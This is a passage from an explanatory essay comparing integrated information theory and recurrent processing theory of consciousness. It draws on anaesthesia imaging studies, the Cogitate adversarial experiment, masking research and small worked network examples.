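| Macaque | 5 | fell | no clear change | no clear change |
| Marmoset | 4 | fell | rose | no clear change |
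| Mouse | 43 | fell under one of two regimens | rose | rose |

Φ_R gave the most consistent result, falling under anaesthesia in every case except a light combination of drugs in mice. Even there, integration fell when the researchers analysed groups of six regions instead of pairs. Φ_R rose again as people woke up, but causal density did not. The three measures disagree even though they come from the same scans, so whether anaesthesia reduces "integration" depends on how researchers define it.

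The strongest evidence that the wiring isn't responsible comes from two macaques with electrodes in the thalamus, a deep brain structure that, under IIT, can influence a complex without belonging to it. Stimulating the central thalamus woke the animals and raised Φ_R while they were still receiving propofol, with no change in the drug or the anatomy. Stimulating a control site, tested in one animal, did not wake it, but weak stimulation there still raised Φ_R somewhat, so Φ_R can rise without a return of behaviour. Across the stimulation experiments, a statistical model with four measures explained 57% of the variation in arousal, and Φ_R accounted for about half of the explained variation.

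Luppi and colleagues also simulated the brain with fixed connections. Φ_R fell when they increased inhibition according to the distribution of a gene that marks certain inhibitory neurons. In the human model, it was about 3% lower than with randomised maps of the gene. In a model of the anaesthetised macaque brain, stimulating the central thalamus raised Φ_R from 0.048 to 0.148. This confirms that the same wiring can support very different values of Φ_R.

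None of these values estimates φ_s, and Luppi and colleagues say they did not intend to test any version of IIT. Φ_R ignores direction, and calculating it does not involve searching for a minimum partition. Luppi and colleagues found higher Φ_R in small circuits with feedback, but Φ_R, like other measures based on recordings, can be positive without feedback.

An average over pairs also can't show where a system divides. Suppose all pairs among 100 regions contribute equally, and the regions then split into two groups of 50 with no influence between them. Of the 4,950 pairs, only the 2,450 within a group would still contribute, so the average would fall by about half. It would fall by about as much if every pair stayed connected but lost half its Φ_R. φ_s would be zero for the divided network but could be positive for the connected one.

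### When feedback itself weakens

Anaesthetics may affect feedback directly. The large output neurons of the cortex have basal branches near the cell body and an apical branch that reaches towards the surface, where many feedback connections from other areas end. Luppi and colleagues cite experiments in mice in which anaesthetics, including ketamine, decoupled the apical branch from the basal branches. Switching off part of the thalamus had the same effect. A feedback signal can then reach the apical branch but have little influence on whether the neuron fires.

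In this case, recurrence and integration are lost together, so researchers can't tell from a lower Φ_R which loss matters. A wiring diagram would still show feedback, but in IIT a connection that can't affect its target under any intervention counts as absent. If the decoupling were complete and left influence running only one way between areas, φ_s would be zero because there was no feedback. That would illustrate IIT's requirement for feedback, not a failure of integration despite feedback.

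Causal density did not fall clearly in either monkey species, although Φ_R did. This doesn't by itself show that feedback survived the loss of integration, because causal density adds influence in both directions, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Luppi and colleagues also measured the difference between the directions, which fell under anaesthesia. This counts against a simple shift to one-way influence, although the difference could also have shrunk because both directions weakened. Functional MRI measures slow changes in blood oxygen, so it can't track a signal that goes out and comes back within a fraction of a second.

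People can also have experiences under some anaesthetics without responding to anything, and animals can't report afterwards whether they had any. A measure that tracks responsiveness may therefore decrease while the subject is still conscious.

### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium tested what IIT's proponents expect to find in a fully conscious brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

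The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Every picture was clearly visible, unlike in masking experiments.

IIT's proponents expect the main complex to lie mostly in the back of the cortex. They made three predictions about this region:

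- **Content:** Activity there should reveal what a person sees, and adding activity from the prefrontal cortex should not improve the result. The data agreed with this.
- **Duration:** Activity and information about the picture should last as long as the picture does. This passed the agreed criteria, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain showed activity that tracked the duration, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second.
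- **Synchrony:** Areas that respond to faces or objects should stay synchronised with the early visual areas, V1 and V2, in the fast gamma range throughout the experience. This failed.

The researchers measured synchrony by how consistently rhythms in two places kept the same timing. They found it only below 25 cycles per second and for less than 0.75 seconds, and most of it reflected the initial response to the picture. A different method revealed gamma-range links for objects, but these were also brief.

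Ferrante and colleagues call the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT in the study. They also did not find the burst of prefrontal activity that global workspace theory predicts when a picture disappears. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully supported, and that the larger problem is what the measurements can capture.

IIT's proponents replied that sparse coverage may explain the negative result, because only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the relevant synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, and objected that the analysis included electrodes without the sustained activity the original plan required.

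The point about coverage is strong. In the electrode data, the statistical evidence that gamma synchrony was absent ranged from almost none to moderate. The other two replies are weaker. Ferrante and colleagues report similar results when they used only activated electrodes, and two areas that respond to the same picture can briefly synchronise at low frequencies without influencing each other. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from many more neurons.

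IIT's proponents predicted synchrony because they reasoned that units whose causes and effects overlap should tend to fire together. In IIT, such overlaps are relations, which contribute to Φ, so the prediction did not concern φ_s or the minimum partition. Its failure counts against the proponents' account of how visual experience arises in the cortex, but it doesn't show that the back of the cortex has feedback without being integrated. Finding the synchrony would not have established integration either, since a shared input can synchronise areas that have no feedback between them.

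### Testing both directions

The sleep and anaesthesia studies support the claim that a brain can keep its anatomical feedback connections while several proposed signs of integration decline. They don't show that active feedback continues without integration, because the feedback signals may have weakened at the same time.

Researchers could look for active feedback by stimulating two areas in turn and recording the effect of each on the other. If each area still influenced the other during deep sleep while PCI was low, the sleeping cortex would resemble the model pair whose units fall silent after firing. Researchers would still find it hard to conclude that φ_s was zero. If the reliability of Tanabe's original pair fell from 0.75 to 0.55, its φ_s would fall from 0.658 to about 0.083 ibits and the pair would remain integrated, but a brain recording could easily miss an influence that weak.

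## What does the answer mean for recurrent processing theory?

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) concerns the signals neurons are exchanging at a given moment, whereas φ_s measures the difference neurons could make to each other. Doerig and colleagues group RPT with IIT, but their supporters present them as separate theories. In 2022, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness hosted a debate in which Victor Lamme spoke for RPT and Melanie Boly for IIT (Mudrik, 2025).

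### The forward sweep and the return signals

*Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (Lamme, 2006) builds a theory of consciousness on the contrast between feedforward and recurrent processing, which Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema had drawn in a 2000 review. When an image reaches the retina, signals pass up through successive levels of the visual cortex, taking about 10 milliseconds at each. Within 100 to 150 milliseconds, this feedforward sweep has spread through the whole brain and prepared possible movements. During the sweep, neurons respond selectively to colour, motion and even faces. According to Lamme, the sweep produces no reportable experience, whichever areas it reaches.

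Local recurrence begins when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and neurons within an area exchange signals through horizontal connections. This lets areas that process different features share information and group the features into objects. Recurrent activity can then spread to the frontal and parietal areas involved in attention, at which point the person can report what they see.

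Lamme argues that local recurrence is enough for experience and that wider recurrence adds the ability to report it. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), he describes the dispute as being over whether visual consciousness is seeing or knowing that you see. He is more cautious about RPT than some summaries suggest. In 2006 he wrote that we could define consciousness as recurrent processing, but added that he wasn't claiming this definition was ultimately correct.

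### Evidence from masking

In visual masking, a second picture makes an earlier one invisible. Doerig and colleagues describe an experiment in which an arrow appears for 14 milliseconds, followed by another arrow that acts as the mask. People can't see the first arrow, but they respond faster to the second if both point the same way. RPT would predict this effect if the forward sweep can prepare an action without any experience.

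A delay of about 40 milliseconds between the pictures can be enough to hide the first one, according to *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*. RPT's explanation is that the first picture's forward sweep goes ahead as usual, but the second picture's sweep suppresses the recurrent processing that would have followed.

Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007) looked for this missing activity using a textured figure on a textured background. According to Doerig and colleagues' summary of the evidence, when people see the figure, recurrent connections from higher areas increase activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) after about 100 milliseconds. This increase doesn't occur when a mask hides the figure or under anaesthesia.

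A neuron in V1 responds to only a small patch of the image, so it can't detect by itself whether that patch belongs to the figure. In *Is it all about distance, or time?*, part of a paper for the Open MIND collection, Lamme estimates that the necessary information has to travel about 20 millimetres across the visual cortex. Horizontal connections carry some of it, so the late activity doesn't come from higher areas alone.

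Experiments with magnetic stimulation add causal evidence. A pulse over V1 about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears can stop a person from seeing it. A pulse over higher areas has to come earlier to have this effect. If the pulses disrupted only the forward sweep, the pulse over V1 would have to come earlier, because the sweep reaches V1 first. Lamme concludes that the pulse over V1 mainly disrupts signals returning to it.

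These results support a link between recurrence and conscious vision, but perhaps prolonged activity in higher visual areas is what matters, and recurrence is only the usual way of producing it. Lamme cites research in which the duration of activity in face-selective neurons correlated strongly with the visibility of masked faces. He proposes testing this explanation by interrupting feedback to V1 with magnetic pulses while recording from face-selective neurons. If a person still saw the face because those neurons stayed active, recurrence would not be necessary.

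*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* challenges the necessity claim. It proposes that feedforward activity in one layer of V1 corresponds to what we see, while feedback corresponds to what we think about it. On this account, masking experiments may fail to separate whether something is visible from whether a person can detect it. One of the paper's arguments is that mice lack counterparts of the higher areas that RPT requires. That argument is weak without evidence that mice see consciously in the way people do. The distinction between visibility and detection is harder to dismiss, because masking studies rely on what people can detect or report.

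The evidence also varies more than a single sequence of feedforward sweep and feedback would suggest. Biyu J. He's *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* reviews findings that the regions involved in visual awareness, the timing of their activity and the direction of information flow depend on the conditions. Recurrence somewhere may still be required, but this variation makes it harder to generalise from a signal in V1 at 100 milliseconds to all conscious vision. The Cogitate experiment compared IIT with global workspace theory, so it wasn't designed to settle this question for RPT.

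### Is local recurrence enough?

A direct test of sufficiency would look for recurrence without experience. Lamme discusses two experiments that seem to find it. In one, Super and colleagues recorded from V1 in monkeys trained to report textured figures. When the researchers added more trials without a figure, the monkeys became more reluctant to report one, and recurrent signals then appeared even when a monkey failed to report a figure that was present.

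In the other, Scholte and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of letters and report white vowels. Squares sometimes appeared in the textured background. Afterwards, half the participants said they hadn't seen any squares, but brain recordings showed that the squares had caused recurrent interactions between several visual areas.

Lamme denies that either experiment shows an absence of experience. The monkeys may have seen the figures but needed more certainty before responding. The people may have seen the squares but forgotten them by the time they answered. Both replies are plausible, but they make the sufficiency claim hard to test, because defenders of the theory can attribute any missing report to a failure of attention, memory or decision.

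Lamme's positive argument starts from reportable states, in which recurrence extends to frontal and parietal areas. Masked pictures can activate frontal neurons without producing experience, so he infers that recurrence is the essential ingredient. But those experiments show only that frontal activation is insufficient by itself. Experience might still require recurrence that includes frontal areas.

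*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* also finds strong evidence that recurrence may be necessary for consciousness, but no clear evidence that it is sufficient, and no independent sign of experience that could test the claim. Lamme answers that neural evidence should count as much as reports when reports are ambiguous. This is reasonable if researchers already know which neural property matters, but here they are still trying to decide between recurrence and integration.

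### Four cases

The table compares the two theories on four kinds of system. It refers to complexes, not just integrated systems, because of IIT's exclusion rule.

| Case | RPT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Signals return, and the whole system is a complex | experience | experience |
| Signals return, but the system splits | experience | none for the whole; each complex has its own |
| The whole system is a complex but nearly silent | no experience | experience |
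| No signals return, and the system isn't integrated | no experience | none for the whole |

The ring of four copying units described earlier, A→B→C→D→A with a reliability of 0.75, is an example where recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory agree. If A and B stand for an early visual area and C and D for a later one, signals return from the later area to the earlier one, and the whole ring is a complex.

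### When signals return but the system splits

When we add feedback within each area, B still copies A and D still copies C, but A now responds strongly to B and weakly to D. A turns on with probability 0.75 if both are on, 0.65 if only B is on, 0.35 if only D is on and 0.25 if neither is. C responds in the same way, strongly to D and weakly to B.

When all four units are on, D's signal raises A's chance of staying on from 0.65 to 0.75. The later area's feedback therefore affects the earlier area, as RPT requires. Under the current formulas, however, the whole network has a φ_s of 0.058 ibits, while the pair of units in each area has 0.242. The network splits into two complexes, one for each area.

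The split network has more feedback connections than the ring. The added connections create a strong loop inside each area, and the connections between the areas are weakened, so each area is more integrated on its own than the two are together. If the cortex also has strong local loops and weaker long-range ones, evidence that signals return from a higher area to a lower one isn't evidence that both areas belong to one complex.

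A recurrent system can also contain no complex. When both units of the noisy "or" pair are on, each sends a signal to the other, but the pair's φ_s is zero. Neither unit is a complex alone, because while the other unit is on, a unit's own state does not affect what it does next. IIT therefore implies that nothing in the pair has an experience at that moment, whereas RPT implies that something does, if it applies to every system in which signals return.

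### When the system is integrated but nearly silent

Consider two units, each of which turns on with probability 0.9 if the other was on and 0.05 if it was off. If both are off, neither is sending an active signal, and both will stay off about 90% of the time. Yet if an experimenter turned one on, the other would very probably turn on too.

IIT counts this unused influence as causal power. When both units are off, φ_s is 0.148 ibits under the 2026 measure and 1.40 ibits under the 2023 measure. The pair is a complex in both versions because neither unit has a connection to itself. RPT implies that the pair has no experience, because no signal is returning.

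Under the revised measure, a silent network can be integrated only if there is some chance that the silence will end. Large quiet networks can meet this condition more easily than small ones. If each of 10,000 neurons independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of firing at the next step, the chance that all stay silent is only about 37%, and φ_s can be at most about 1.44 ibits. Quietness therefore needn't prevent such a network from being integrated, though this doesn't show that it is.

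Neither theory's condition therefore implies the other's. The "or" pair has returning signals without integration, and the quiet pair has integration without returning signals.

Evidence about silent systems would be especially hard to get. A person can't report an experience without neural activity, and would need some lasting change in the brain to remember it later. Lamme argues that recurrence triggers such changes because it keeps connected neurons active at the same time. If he is right, an experience in a silent brain would leave little trace, so a lack of later reports wouldn't count strongly against IIT.

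### Whose experience would a local circuit have?

Suppose a local visual circuit is recurrent while the person attends to something else. IIT allows several outcomes. If neither the circuit nor any overlapping set has a φ_s above zero, there is no experience there. If the circuit has a higher φ_s than every overlapping set, it has a separate experience. If the circuit is part of a larger complex, it contributes to that complex's experience and has none of its own.

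RPT implies that there is an experience in each of these cases, but recurrence alone doesn't determine whose it is. Lamme addresses this by borrowing from Tononi's 2004 theory, which allows several complexes to exist at once. He suggests that in the experiment with the squares, one complex could represent the letters and another the squares, and both representations would be conscious.

This doesn't fit well with Lamme's suggestion that participants saw the squares and then forgot them. Someone who forgets a square has first seen it. If the experience of the squares belonged to a separate complex under IIT, the subject who answered the questions never had that experience and so could not have forgotten it. Lamme's two explanations therefore describe different events, although both allow recurrence without a report.

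The same choice arises for split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connections between the hemispheres. When an object appears on their left, these patients say they see nothing, but many can draw it with their left hand. Lamme argues that the right hemisphere may be conscious of the object although it can't speak. IIT could support this conclusion if each hemisphere formed its own complex, but the experience would then belong to a different subject from the one that speaks. Whether the hemispheres form separate complexes would depend on how the φ_s of each compares with that of both together, since some indirect connections remain.

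RPT could leave the question of ownership open and explain only when a visual representation becomes conscious. But it would then need another theory to explain why a person usually has one visual scene and not a separate experience for every recurrent circuit.

### Is recurrence too common?

As *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* states RPT, any system is conscious if it feeds information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Many systems that few people regard as conscious do this. In the knee-jerk reflex, a stretched muscle excites a sensory neuron, which excites a motor neuron, which makes the same muscle contract and so relieves the stretch. This loop can still work when a spinal injury has cut off all feeling from the leg. A one-bit memory circuit on a chip also contains such a loop.

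A defender of the theory can exclude the knee-jerk reflex, whose loop runs through the muscle, by requiring the loop to run between neurons. This doesn't exclude the memory circuit unless the theory also requires neurons, and it doesn't exclude any of the small recurrent circuits in the nervous system.

Lamme discusses this problem in *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, where he asks whether we should accept panpsychism, the view that all beings or even lifeless objects have experience, or whether theories need further conditions that set a lower limit on what can be conscious. His papers contain several conditions that could do this.

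In 2006 he referred to recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength". Requiring strength alone won't exclude the memory circuit, because the circuit's output almost completely determines its next state.

He also connected recurrence with synaptic plasticity, the changes in connections between neurons that underlie learning, and with NMDA receptors, which help produce these changes. This would exclude a memory circuit with fixed connections. It also predicts that people will learn about the colour they experience and not about the physical wavelength of the light, even when they can't report what they have learned. But plasticity explains how an experience could affect the brain later. Showing that the experience itself requires plasticity would take a further argument, since a brain that temporarily couldn't store anything new might still see.

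*Is it all about distance, or time?* points to the long distances and extended processing involved in conscious vision, which distinguish visual grouping from a reflex or a single memory circuit. But physical distance alone is a poor criterion, because two switches connected by a 20-millimetre wire would meet it. Distance may matter only because many different neurons have to interact along the way, and requiring that interaction comes close to requiring integration.

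### Could integration be the further condition?

A combined theory could require signals to return and the circuit to belong to a complex. This would exclude one-way chains of separate loops and the "or" pair when both units are on. Under the 2026 measure, it would also exclude perfectly deterministic memory circuits. The combined theory would also have borders, so it could distinguish one experience from several.

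The combined theory wouldn't set much of a lower limit on how simple a conscious system can be. Tanabe's pair of noisy copying units is a complex, and signals loop back within it whenever its units are active. IIT's supporters accept that very simple systems have very simple experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using an earlier version of IIT, gives the example of a light sensor made of two interacting elements. To exclude such devices, the combined theory would need a minimum amount of Φ, and neither theory gives a reason to choose any particular value.

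The combination would also remove RPT's main practical advantage. Lamme wants to use neural measurements to assess consciousness in animals and in people who are in comas or under anaesthesia, without relying on behaviour. Researchers can look for late activity in V1, but to assess integration they would have to use the same indirect measures as IIT, with the same uncertainty about where a system divides.

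φ_s would not explain masking by itself either. A viewer who misses a masked picture is still awake and conscious of the mask, so the main complex may persist whether or not the picture is visible. φ_s and exclusion determine only which units form that complex, not what the viewer experiences. A defender of RPT could use the complex to identify the subject of the experience, and returning signals to determine which pictures that subject sees. This view is coherent, but IIT's supporters would reject the claim about returning signals, because in their theory silent units also shape the experience.

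### Options for a defender of RPT

Adopting IIT's test in full would tell RPT where the borders of a conscious system lie, but little of RPT would remain. A complex would be conscious even when silent, and recurrent activity in a circuit outside every complex would not make that circuit conscious. Recurrent activity would be a sign of experience in awake brains, but experience would no longer consist in it. Requiring recurrence in addition to IIT's test would preserve more of RPT, but the theory would still lose the claim that most clearly separates it from its rivals, that local recurrence is sufficient for consciousness.

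Restricting RPT to certain brain circuits keeps its evidence relevant and avoids implying that memory chips are conscious. A defender could say that recurrence produces visual experience only between sensory areas of the cortex, in a brain that is otherwise in a suitable state. Closer To Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* reports a related criticism, that recurrent loops may need such background conditions. But the restricted theory would no longer explain why these circuits produce experience when others don't. It would also offer little guidance about animals with different brains, and none about machines, for which researchers have used recurrence as an indicator of consciousness.

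A defender can also reject φ_s as a test for experience. There are good reasons to doubt it, including its dependence on how IIT counts possible connections and the 2026 reversal of its treatment of deterministic systems. The split network and the quiet pair would then be harmless to RPT, because neither result would be evidence about consciousness. But RPT would still have to explain why one person has one visual scene and why a simple loop has no experience, and integration might have helped with both. The unfolding argument would also remain a problem, since it applies to any theory that requires feedback.

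Of these options, restricting the theory to brain circuits fits the current evidence best. Masking and magnetic stimulation experiments test particular pathways in brains that are already capable of consciousness, and they support a role for recurrence there. They don't support the broader claim that recurrence is enough for consciousness in every system, and adding φ_s wouldn't change that.
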